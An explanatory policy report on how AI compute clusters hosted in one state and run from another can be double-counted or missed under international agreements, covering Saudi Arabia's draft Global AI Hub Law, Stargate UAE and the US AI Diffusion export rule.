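# Double-counted and uncounted AI compute: clusters hosted in one state and run from another

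## How one cluster can be counted twice or not at all

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) may cap the computing power that each state holds, list it, or send inspectors. Each of these requires deciding which state is responsible for which machines. This is usually easy, because a company runs its machines in its home state. It is harder when the machines are in one state and a company or government of another state runs them. Both states may report the machines, which double-counts them and makes the world total too high. Or each state may leave the reporting to the other, so that the machines go uncounted, the total is too low, and neither state is responsible for them.

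### Chips, clusters and the parties to them

AI chips are processors that developers use in large numbers to train and run AI models. "Compute" means the capacity these chips provide. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected to work together, usually in one data centre.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so counting them is of little use. Analysts instead convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2023. In its *FAQ*, the research group Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s make about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is a convention, and a chip that excels at one kind of task may do much worse at another, as Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs.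 Compute South*, their census of the places where cloud companies offer AI chips. Two honest states could therefore report different sizes for the same cluster because they converted differently.

An agreement can set the conversion formula in an annex, but attributing a cluster to a state takes more work because several parties have a connection to it. The host state is the state where the cluster stands. The operator is the company or public body that runs it day to day. The owner has title to the chips and may or may not be the operator. The customer rents time on them. At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which has about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner, and the customer is OpenAI. Both companies are American and the site is in the United States, so the United States is responsible for it under any test. If the same contracts covered a site in Norway,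 Norway and the United States would both have a claim. If a French company rented the chips, France would have one too. An enclave cluster is one that stands in one state while another state's company or government runs it, or another state's law governs it.

The customer is a poor basis for counting compute, because customers change and outsiders often cannot tell who they are. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centres acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site can fail to show who uses it and how much of it they use. When an AI developer rents from a cloud company, Epoch AI credits the compute to the cloud company. This is sensible, but a government could choose a different rule.

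A country's score can depend heavily on whether the test is where companies have their headquarters or where the activity takes place. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), which covers the whole chain from raw materials to finished models, links Switzerland to nine positions by headquarters but only one by territory. Vietnam has one position by headquarters and four by territory. The report adds that neither kind of link is enough on its own to show that the government controls anything.

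### Territory and nationality

When a cluster is hosted in one state and run from another, international law can give both states a lawful claim to authority over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two relevant principles, following the *Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a standard summary of that law. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. These principles can overlap. For example, the United States and China have both passed laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it, while the country where the servers are located can apply its own law to the same facility.

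Each principle has a matching way to keep the books. Territorial attribution assigns a cluster to the host state. Operator attribution assigns it to the operator's state, meaning the state whose national the operator is or which controls the operator. (Whether a subsidiary has the nationality of the place where it registered or of its parent company is a dispute of its own.)

In practice, the state that hosts a cluster tends to have more control over it than the state it is run from. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that laws meant to cover machines abroad are hard to enforce and that other states may contest them. Inspectors also need physical access to the site, which the host can control with its police. But a host may know little about what happens on the chips, whereas an operator can keep records of it, which is why Richardson and colleagues see operators as possible record-keepers and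 verifiers. They also distinguish a government's claim over a cluster from its control, because its ability to compel anything depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing treaties.

An embassy is legally part of the host state's territory, despite the popular idea that it is foreign soil, so treating a foreign-run site like an embassy would not remove the overlap. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 makes embassy premises inviolable, so the host's officials may not enter without the consent of the head of mission. But it does not remove the premises from the host's territory, and it requires diplomats to respect the host's laws. An English court applied this principle in *Radwan v Radwan* in 1972, holding that a man who pronounced a divorce inside the Egyptian consulate in London had done so in England.

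Governments have started to apply the idea of an embassy to data centres, as Saudi Arabia does in its draft Global AI Hub Law. A cluster with embassy-like protection is still on the host's territory. If the host counts compute by territory, it has to declare a cluster that it has promised not to enter and may well not regard as its own.

### A worked example with two states

Suppose state H has 200,000 H100-equivalents of its own at home, and state O has 1 million. A company from O also runs a cluster of 100,000 in H, so the true total is 1.3 million. What each state declares depends on the rule it applies to the company's cluster.

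| H counts by | O counts by | H declares | O declares | Sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| territory | territory | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 0 |
| operator | operator | 200 | 1,100 | 1,300 | 0 |
| territory | operator | 300 | 1,100 | 1,400 | +100 |
| operator | territory | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | −100 |

Either rule gives the right sum if both states use it. Errors arise when the states use different rules, even if both report honestly. In the bottom row, each government can defend its figure because H does not run the cluster and O does not host it.

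The general formula follows from simple bookkeeping. Suppose that a cluster has size *s* and that *n* states count it. It adds *s* × *n* to the sum of the declarations, but only *s* to the true total. Subtract one from the other, do the same for every cluster, and add up the results:

error = Σ *s* × (*n* − 1)

A cluster adds no error to the sum if exactly one state counts it. If two states count it, the sum is too high by the cluster's full size, and if no state counts it, the sum is too low by the same amount. More than two states can count the same cluster. Suppose the chips in the cluster of 100 belonged to a bank in a third state. If that state counted by ownership, the host state H by territory, and the operator's state O by operator, the cluster would be counted three times and the sum would be 200 too high.

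Because the terms can be positive or negative, they can cancel. If a company from H also runs a cluster of 100 in O, the true total in the example rises to 1,400. H counts by territory and O by operator, as in the third row of the table. H declares its own 200 plus the 100 that O's company runs on its soil, for a total of 300. O declares its own 1,000 plus the same 100, for a total of 1,100. The declarations sum to the true total of 1,400, even though both states counted O's cluster in H and neither counted H's cluster in O.

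If both states had counted by territory throughout, H would have declared 300 and O 1,100, the same figures they actually declared. The national totals and the world total can therefore all be correct even though neither state counted a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. A stricter measure ignores the signs of the errors by adding up *s* × |*n* − 1|, which gives 200 here instead of zero. But computing it requires knowing which state counted which cluster, and national totals do not contain that information.

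Comparing both partners' records can reveal large discrepancies, as it has in trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz reports this mismatch in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The comparison was possible because customs records identify the trading partner. A declaration of just "300" does not identify the other country, so it cannot be checked this way.

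### What the numbers are for

How much each error matters depends on what an agreement does with the declarations.

Both errors cause problems under national caps. Suppose the parties assume territorial attribution and set caps of 300 for H and 1,000 for O. If both states count the enclave cluster, O declares 1,100 and seems to be in breach, although nobody has added any chips. If neither counts it, H declares 200 and can add another 100 at home before it reaches its cap. If it does, the real total is 1,400 but the declarations sum to 1,300.

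A register is a list of individual clusters or chips, which inspectors can use to decide where to go. Omissions matter most in a register because comparing entries won't reveal them, and somebody has to go out and find the site. Duplicates are easier to fix, since two entries for one cluster will share an address and a clerk can merge them. Drafters of AI agreements seem to have had this use of a list most in mind. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing such agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and two include a cap on chip production.

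In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, most existing chips come under control through the declarations that states make when they join. Other methods have to detect whatever those declarations miss. Satellites reliably pick out sites above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may fail below that. The cluster of 100,000 in the example is well above that threshold and would not be hard to find, but a satellite image cannot show which of the two governments should have declared it. A small enclave cluster might be missed by both the declarations and the satellites.

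An agreement might also allocate votes, or shares of some benefit, in proportion to declared holdings, which gives both states a reason to count the same cluster. If O counts the enclave cluster, H gets 15.4% of the votes by leaving it out (200 of 1,300) and 21.4% by counting it too (300 of 1,400). O gains less, raising its share from 76.9% to 78.6% if it counts the cluster when H already does. With more members, double counting reduces the shares of states that have no such cluster to claim. A cap on holdings instead gives each state a reason to disclaim the cluster.

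### How much compute is at stake

Richardson and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how often host and operator belong to different states. They searched 193 countries and compiled a dataset of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, built or planned, with a recorded investment of $360 billion. For each project, they tried to identify the company that ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it.

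US companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the US share of the value was 56%. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of the total value, and Chinese companies for 5% (most of it inside China). The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which accounted for 36% of the value. Without those projects, the US share of the value is about 75%.

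Richardson and colleagues use this to estimate how far American jurisdiction might reach. They take an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, add 48% of the remaining 46%, and get 76%. By the same arithmetic, if the United States declared all the capacity on its soil plus all the capacity its companies run abroad, and every other state declared the capacity on its own soil, about 22% of the world's capacity would be counted twice and the declarations would add up to 122% of the actual total.

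A newer estimate lowers that figure somewhat. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, which draws on customs records, put 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States as of October 2026, and about 10% in China. If 28% of AI compute is abroad and American operators run 56% of it, the overlap would be closer to 16%. This calculation combines two datasets that were not designed to be used together, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

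The dataset has limits that affect all of these figures. Collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then. The dataset uses investment value as a proxy for compute, which assumes that a dollar buys the same capacity everywhere. Public information on China is limited, and many projects disclosed no value. The standard search prompt used the term "sovereign compute projects", which may have favoured government-backed projects. The definition of an operator is also loose enough that two companies can qualify for the same site. The researchers' starting list includes both Amazon's cloud business and Equinix, which mostly rents out space for tenants' own machines. In an Equinix building, the company that maintains the power supply and the company that runs the chips can have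 different nationalities.

The missing operators are harder to interpret. Public sources name no operator for more than half of these projects, but some of the projects were only plans and may not have had one yet. A host government also presumably knows more about the sites on its soil than a researcher can find online. Still, under operator attribution, a state can count only the clusters whose operator it knows.

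Data on chips are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report, from Epoch AI's data, that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to an owning company, but only 15% to an identified facility. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in a general category for China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

The "chips" are almost certainly H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI put total sales at about 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. A state that counts chips on delivery will therefore disagree with one that counts them on installation, even about a cluster both acknowledge. The 15% seems to come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which put 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then at 13 large American sites.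 The same sites would make up about 12% of the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025.

The location figure has since improved considerably. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported covering 44% of the world's AI compute across 86 sites. By December 3, Epoch AI put the figure at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. But most of the sites are in the United States, and the method can miss sites below 100 megawatts, so coverage is thinnest in the countries that would host American-run enclave clusters.

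Lists of compute by owner cannot be matched to lists by location, because Epoch AI's ownership data do not record the country where the chips are. Five American companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The American share by location is 72%, according to the customs records. The two percentages are similar but cover different machines. The five companies have data centres abroad, and the largest known AI site in the United States, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to SpaceX's AI business, which is not one of the five.

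## Foreign data centres under Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia wants foreign governments and technology companies to run data centres in the kingdom under their own countries' laws, and in April 2025 it published a draft Global AI Hub Law to allow this. The law would create enclave clusters, which could be counted under the host state, the operator's state or, as a third option, the state whose law governs the data inside.

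### The draft and its status

The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), which regulates Saudi data centres and cloud services, released the draft law on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. In its announcement, CST (2025) offered one kind of data centre to foreign governments and two kinds to large AI and cloud companies with customers worldwide. As O'Connell (2025) points out in *KSA*, "AI" appears only in the draft's title, while the provisions refer to "advanced technologies", so they would cover a room of ordinary file servers as well as a cluster of AI chips.

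The draft builds on the "data embassy", a data centre in one country that operates under another country's law. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the practice to a 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, under which Estonia keeps copies of government databases in Luxembourg. Backup copies need little computing power, so it would hardly matter which country counted the machines. The Saudi draft opens a similar arrangement to commercial operators, whose clusters could be far larger.

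The draft had not become law by mid-2026. In May 2026, the law firm CMS's guide *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* still described it as a draft not in force. In July, DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) listed nine new Saudi instruments on AI and data, and the hub law was not among them. If the law passes, it will take effect sixty days after the official gazette publishes it. Until then, no data centre can have hub status, and the final text may differ from the draft.

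### The three kinds of hub

A hub can be a whole data centre or a physically isolated and clearly marked section of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025).

A foreign government runs a **Private Hub** for its exclusive use. The government needs a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia, which makes it a "guest country". The guest country's law governs the hub. The hub's staff, premises, communications and data receive immunities like those of an embassy, which could keep out international inspectors. The agreement sets the extent of these immunities. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025) adds that Saudi Arabia must protect the hub and provide the resources it needs. Saudi officials may enter only in emergencies such as a fire.

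A company runs an **Extended Hub** under a guest country's law, either for its own services or for its subscribers. The operator and the guest country must each have an agreement with the Saudi authorities. The guest country must also guarantee that the operator complies with the relevant laws, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*.

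Lawyers disagree about how well the draft protects an Extended Hub from Saudi intervention. Al Tamimi & Company read the Private Hub provisions as applying to Extended Hubs too, unless the parties agree otherwise. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds the wording on privileges unclear. Either way, Saudi law normally still applies to whatever the operator does outside the hub.

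Singh (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*, describes the operator of an Extended Hub as either local or foreign, so the operator apparently does not have to come from the guest country. An American company could then run a hub in Saudi Arabia under French law, which would give three states a claim to it.

A **Virtual Hub** is a commercial service run by a provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia. It needs the approval of the Saudi authorities but no bilateral agreement. Foreign law governs only the "customer content", meaning the software, data, text, images and other material that customers store or process there. That law comes from a "designated foreign state", which must be a state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated.

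The courts of the designated state have exclusive jurisdiction over this content. They can order its preservation or disclosure, and Saudi authorities will help enforce their final orders. But Saudi Arabia may act if it reasonably considers that hosting or processing the content could harm the kingdom or another state, or interfere in another state's internal affairs.

The Saudi Council of Ministers could end any of these arrangements to protect national security or sovereignty, or because diplomatic relations had ended. The law would continue to apply to a Virtual Hub for at least 120 days so that customers could move their data, while the bilateral agreement would set this period for a Private or Extended Hub. Pinsent Masons report a general clause that nothing in the law may be read as prejudicing Saudi sovereignty. This clause and the power to terminate make it hard to argue that Saudi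 Arabia would be giving up its territorial claim to the hubs.

### Who would count each hub

Governing-law attribution would assign a cluster to the state whose law governs the data in it. The table compares this test with the two from the previous section.

| Hub | Territorial attribution | Operator attribution | Governing-law attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Saudi Arabia | guest country | guest country |
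| Extended | Saudi Arabia | operator's state, which may not be the guest country | guest country |
| Virtual | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia, if incorporation decides the provider's nationality | each designated foreign state |

The Private Hub follows the usual pattern of an enclave cluster, with a foreign operator on the host's territory. In the Virtual Hub, the territory and the operator are both Saudi, and only the governing law is foreign. Territorial and operator attribution both assign the Virtual Hub to Saudi Arabia, so it is counted once if every state uses either test. Part of it can be counted twice if a designated state claims a share because its courts have jurisdiction, and it can go uncounted if Saudi Arabia leaves it out for the same reason.

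Even this depends on how an agreement defines the provider's nationality. CST is trying to attract large cloud companies, and one of them could set up a Saudi subsidiary to run a Virtual Hub. If the agreement treats an American company's subsidiary as American, operator attribution assigns the hub to the United States. If the hub's customers were German, the three tests would then assign it to three different states.

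Looking at the governing law is reasonable, because a state whose courts can demand records from a cluster may be able to find out what its users are doing, which the host state often cannot. But in a Virtual Hub the foreign law covers the customers' content and the chips stay under Saudi law, so a court order for a customer's files need not reveal how many chips the provider has.

A Virtual Hub may also serve customers from several designated states at once. If the provider reassigns a chip from a German customer to a Japanese one, the governing law changes even though the chip stays where it is. Dividing the hub by governing law therefore has the same weakness as dividing it by customer.

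A Private Hub avoids this problem because one government is both the operator and the only user, but that also means a governing-law test adds nothing to the operator test. The governing-law test is most distinctive for an Extended Hub with an operator from a third state, where it assigns the cluster to one country regardless of who the customers are. Even then, if Saudi Arabia ended the agreement and the operator stayed on under Saudi law, the cluster would move from the guest country's total to Saudi Arabia's without any change to the machines.

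Because a hub can be part of a building, an agreement must also specify what a single entry in a declaration covers. Suppose one Saudi data centre holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, divided as follows:

- 20,000 in a Private Hub
- 30,000 in an Extended Hub, whose operator is neither Saudi nor from the guest country
- 40,000 in a Virtual Hub with a Saudi-owned provider
- 10,000 in ordinary use under Saudi law, with a Saudi operator

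Saudi Arabia would declare 100,000 if it counted by territory, 50,000 if it counted by operator and 10,000 if it counted by governing law. The declarations for the building would total 10,000 if Saudi Arabia counted by governing law and every other state counted by territory. They would total 220,000 if Saudi Arabia counted by territory and every foreign state counted whatever it could claim by operator or by governing law. In that case, foreign states would add 20,000 for the Private Hub, 40,000 for the Virtual Hub and 60,000 for the Extended Hub to the Saudi figure. The Extended Hub would add 60,000 because the guest country and the operator's state would each count it.

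Matching addresses would not be enough to remove these duplicates. If Saudi Arabia lists 100,000 for a building and the guest country lists 20,000 for a hub at the same address, a clerk cannot tell whether the 20,000 is included in the 100,000 or additional to it. Separate entries for each hub would solve this, and the draft's requirement of physical isolation provides a boundary. But the boundary could be hard to police, because an operator might run an Extended Hub in one hall and an ordinary Saudi data centre in the next, and a satellite image would show only the building.

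### What the Saudi register would record

Under the draft, a "competent authority" designated by the Council of Ministers would approve and oversee the hubs. O'Connell says its duties would include keeping a register of all hubs, with the corresponding foreign states and agreements. Singh expects that operators of Virtual Hubs would have to keep detailed records and be ready for audits. The published summaries mention no duty to report chips, electricity use or computing capacity. The law firms wrote them for companies that would have to do such reporting, so they would probably have mentioned this duty if the draft contained one.

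The same gap may exist in wider proposals for data embassies. ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* describes a common framework from the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain. The framework's five headings are political commitment, legal basis and scope, data management, technical safeguards and operational rules. Capacity has no heading of its own, though it might come up under one of these.

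Still, the Saudi register would name the foreign state connected with each hub, which national totals do not. Saudi Arabia could send each of those states a list of the hubs connected with it and ask whether it had declared them too. For the comparison to be useful, the register would also need to record each hub's capacity and the operator's nationality.

Capacity would be hardest to determine for a Private Hub, because Saudi officials could not routinely enter to count the chips. They could estimate it from the electricity supply. At the rough ratio of 10 megawatts to 10,000 H100-equivalents, a hub drawing 20 megawatts would hold about 20,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate would be too low if the hub used newer chips, which do more computing per watt, and too high if much of the power went to ordinary servers.

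### Stargate UAE and its several claimants

Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster planned for Abu Dhabi in the neighbouring United Arab Emirates (UAE), already has the mix of parties that the Saudi draft would allow. The Emirati company G42 is to build it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, according to the announcement on the Emirati president's official website (*Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE*, 2025). Nvidia supplies the chips, Cisco provides security and networking, and the Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner.

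Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati president's brother and national-security adviser, controls G42, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. G42 is also paying for the buildings, but that does not establish who owns the chips. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* describes the compute as intended for US companies.

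| State | Reason to claim the cluster | Reason to disclaim it |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | It stands in Abu Dhabi, and an Emirati company builds it | American companies run it, mainly for American users |
| United States | OpenAI and Oracle run it, and US companies are the intended users | It stands abroad, in buildings that G42 pays for |
| Japan | SoftBank is a partner and might finance or own part of it | It is outside Japan, and SoftBank does not run it |
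| Any other customer's state | Its companies may rent capacity | It neither hosts nor runs the cluster |

The UAE and the United States have by far the strongest claims. Japan would have a claim only if SoftBank owned some of the chips and an agreement counted compute by ownership. Supplying the chips is too weak a basis for a claim, since the United States could otherwise claim most of the world's AI clusters through Nvidia. The US government does have some influence over the project because it had to approve the chip exports. According to Computer Weekly, some analysts saw a similar link in Saudi Arabia and expected the hub law to help the kingdom obtain restricted American chips.

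OpenAI and Oracle share the operator role, but both are American, so the cluster is still attributed to one country. If one of them were French, operator attribution would need another rule for dividing the cluster between the two countries or choosing one of them.

The governing-law test is harder to apply. Emirati law applies to the site by default. The companies could choose another law in their contracts, but choosing New York law for commercial disputes would not give American authorities jurisdiction over the site. A government-to-government agreement could go further. An agreement that counted compute by governing law would have to distinguish these cases.

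The claimants might also disagree about how much there is to count. In December 2025, The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* reported that the first 200 megawatts would be ready in that quarter. Informa Connect still listed that quarter as a target in mid-2026. The quarter has since ended, but these forecasts don't show that the chips are running. G42 expected the full gigawatt to take three years, while Varghese, in *New update on Stargate UAE*, called the full timeline unconfirmed.

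The planned 5-gigawatt campus around the cluster is even less certain. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* reported that the remaining 4 gigawatts were still under discussion with other US cloud companies. At the same rough ratio, the first phase would hold about 200,000 H100-equivalents, Stargate UAE about 1 million and the whole campus about 5 million. Two governments could agree that the UAE should count the site and still report figures that differ by a factor of 25, if one counted only the first phase and the other counted the whole campus.

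Saudi Arabia also plans far more capacity than it has installed. Humain, the AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, aims for 1.9 gigawatts. *Saudi Arabia's data center race* (Diaaeddine, 2026) reports that all Saudi data centres had about 440 megawatts of installed capacity in 2025, up from 68 megawatts in 2021. That figure covers data centres of every kind, so the capacity that runs AI chips is smaller.

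## US export rules that limited AI chips by country and by company headquarters

The Saudi draft would create foreign-run hubs without measuring their computing power. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule that measured computing power to limit how many advanced AI chips most countries could obtain. The rule, usually called the AI Diffusion rule, is the closest thing to a law that set national compute totals.

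BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave exporters until 15 May to comply with its main requirements. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, but it formally did so only with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), effective 19 November 2026. The 2026 document notes that nobody had enforced the older rule, so there is no record of how its limits would have worked in practice.

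### The unit and the country allocations

BIS measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Dividing another chip's TPP by the H100's usually gives a figure close to Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, but the figure is twice as high as Epoch AI's for a chip that runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16.

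The rule sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 favoured partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, had no national limit. BIS would normally refuse licences for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Every other country received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100-equivalents. BIS would normally approve licences up to that figure and refuse them beyond it (BIS, 2025). A government that gave the United States security assurances could receive up to double its allocation.

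BIS described the allocation as an "installed base", meaning the chips in place, but planned to measure it by adding up the TPP it had licensed to each destination since the start of 2025. Unused licences and chips that had burned out would therefore still count. Sales within a country also needed a licence, so on a literal reading a chip that one local company sold to another would count twice. BIS might have corrected for this, but the text contains no step for doing so.

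Small orders did not count toward a country's allocation. Each buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts this at roughly 1,700 advanced chips. The limit applied to the ultimate parent that owned the chips, so a company could not get a larger quota by creating subsidiaries. But thirty unrelated buyers in one country could together import 51,000 H100-equivalents a year, more than the country's entire three-year allocation.

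### Separate limits for approved companies

Large companies could avoid the country allocations by becoming "validated end users". BIS vetted these companies in advance, so they did not need a licence for each order. Data centres had two kinds of validated end user status.

A company was eligible for universal status if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in a favoured country. A universal company could place at most 25% of its AI computing power outside the favoured countries, and at most 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The percentages applied to the total processing performance (TPP) of all advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries.

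Companies from almost anywhere except arms-embargoed countries and Macau could get national status, which covered one host country at a time. The limit for each company in each country started at 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100-equivalents) and rose to 5,064 million in 2027 (about 320,000). At the 2027 limit, a single company could have held more than six times its host country's own allocation.

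Neither kind of company counted against the host country's allocation. The 790 million TPP therefore limited only what BIS would license to everyone else, and the rule did not cap the total compute on a country's territory.

### How the rule charged each shipment to one limit

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* illustrates the separation with an imaginary company, ABC. Without validated status, ABC needs a licence, and its chips count against the host country. Once ABC gains national status, new chips count against its own limit instead. Put together with the rest of the rule, the sequence for a shipment runs roughly as follows:

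1. If the site is in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, or the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, BIS presumes refusal and charges no allocation.
2. If the site, the buyer's headquarters and the ultimate parent's headquarters are all in favoured countries, the exporter can ship without a quantity limit.
3. If the buyer has universal status, the chips count towards that company's percentages.
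4. If the buyer has national status for the host country, they count towards that company's limit there.
5. If the order fits within the small-order exception, it uses up part of the buyer's yearly quota.
6. Otherwise the exporter needs a licence, and BIS charges the host country's allocation.

A universal company's chip could count towards both the 7% and the 25%, but these were two limits on the same company. The host and the company never shared a charge. (Negotiators dealing with tanks in Europe chose differently and applied a national and a territorial limit to the same tank.)

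This worked on paper largely because one agency, BIS, issued every authorisation and kept every account. If the host state had kept the country account and the United States had kept the company account, each would have needed to know which route a chip had taken.

Although BIS kept both counts, the same chips could count toward both a country's limit and a company's. Suppose ABC bought 20,000 H100-equivalents under licence before it gained national status. Those chips were already in the host country's running total of licences, and they also counted toward ABC's new limit, which covered its installed base. BIS did not say whether it would subtract them from the host's total.

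The rule was also unclear about licences for companies building outside their home country. An American company without validated status could build in a capped country, and the example of ABC suggests that its chips would count against the host's allocation. The rule leaned towards approval for any company headquartered in a favoured country, but it also required refusal once the host's allocation was full. The law firm Perkins Coie, in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, read the allocations as applying only to "all other exports", which would let the American company build past the host's cap.

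If an Emirati company without validated status built a cluster in France, it needed a licence, which BIS would normally grant. The chips counted against no country's allocation, because France had none and the Emirati allocation covered only chips licensed for export to the Emirates.

### The same cluster under two companies

For example, an American company with universal status might own and run a cluster of 30,000 H100-equivalents (475 million TPP) in a capped country H that has used none of its allocation. If the company has 500,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, the cluster is 6% of its total, which is under the 7% limit.

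The American company then sells the cluster to a company from H. Universal status did not cover sales to other companies, so the buyer needs its own authorisation. The type of authorisation determines which account BIS counts the cluster against.

| Owner and operator | Charged to H's allocation | Left for H | Charged to a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company with universal status | 0 | 790m TPP | 6% of the US company's total |
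| Local company under licence | 475m TPP | 315m TPP | none |
| Local company with national status | 0 | 790m TPP | 475m TPP of the local company's limit |

The chips stay in the same building throughout, so territorial attribution would assign them to H in every row. Operator attribution would assign them to the United States before the sale and to H afterward.

If H had already used half its allocation, a sale that needed a license would bring the total to 870 million TPP, and BIS would refuse the license. A host near its cap would have a reason to leave its largest clusters to foreign companies, or to seek national status for its own companies.

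The companies could not have avoided this by changing only the operator. If another company operated a universal company's chips, it also needed universal status, which a locally owned company from H could not get. Renting was easier. If the American company kept the cluster and rented all of it to a customer in H, the chips would stay on the American company's account, although the rule put limits on the customer using them to train the most advanced models.

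### Headquarters, ultimate parents and chips already in place

BIS judged a company's nationality by the locations of its headquarters and ultimate parent, which can be in different countries. A company with its headquarters in France and its ultimate parent in the Emirates met the basic condition for universal status, because only one of the two had to be in a favoured country. It could not use the unlimited route for shipments within that group of countries, because that required both to be in favoured countries. A licensing agency can be generous in one provision and strict in another, but a count of national compute has to assign each company to a single country.

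Joint ventures made the problem worse. If an American and an Emirati company each own half of a venture, neither is clearly its ultimate parent. BIS told companies that would jointly own and operate a site under national status to apply together, but did not specify whose headquarters would decide the venture's nationality. The rule also did not define "subsidiary", so if two companies with universal status owned a venture, they might each have had to count all of its chips.

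A takeover could leave a cluster uncounted. If an Emirati group bought an American universal company and moved its headquarters to Abu Dhabi, the company would no longer qualify and would have to notify BIS, which could revoke its status. But no chips would have crossed a border, and the same legal entity would still hold them, so it is unclear whether anyone would need a licence. Without a licence, BIS would have nothing to count against the host country's allocation.

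The rules treated chips already in place differently depending on who owned them. A local company's chips did not count toward the country allocations if they had been exported before 2025. If the company sold those chips to a neighbour in 2025, the sale would need a licence and the chips would count toward the host's total for the first time. A universal company's percentages covered all the advanced chips it owned, whatever their age.

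The rule would have given BIS much of the data for a register. Validated companies had to report twice a year on their chips at each facility. But the facility-level requirement covered chips installed in data centres "except" those in countries outside the favoured group, which, read literally, leaves out the capped countries. This was probably a drafting error, since the same paragraph requires a complete account and BIS also wanted an aggregate breakdown that included those countries.

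### Counting by the customer

The decision not to enforce the rule also cast doubt on an older headquarters test. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even outside the country. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described concerns that Chinese companies had bought such chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) said the older requirement still applied, but allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators to keep using the chips they already had. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS had not defined the term.

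A Chinese company did not need a subsidiary if it could rent the same chips from somebody else. The rule of 19 November 2026 addresses this by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100-equivalents.

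Attribution by customer would assign a cluster to the state of the company that uses its computing power. The table compares this test with the other two for clusters outside China.

| Cluster | Host state | Operator's state | Customer's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Malaysia, run by a Chinese company's subsidiary for its parent | Malaysia | China | China |
| In Malaysia, run by a US company for a Chinese customer | Malaysia | United States | China |
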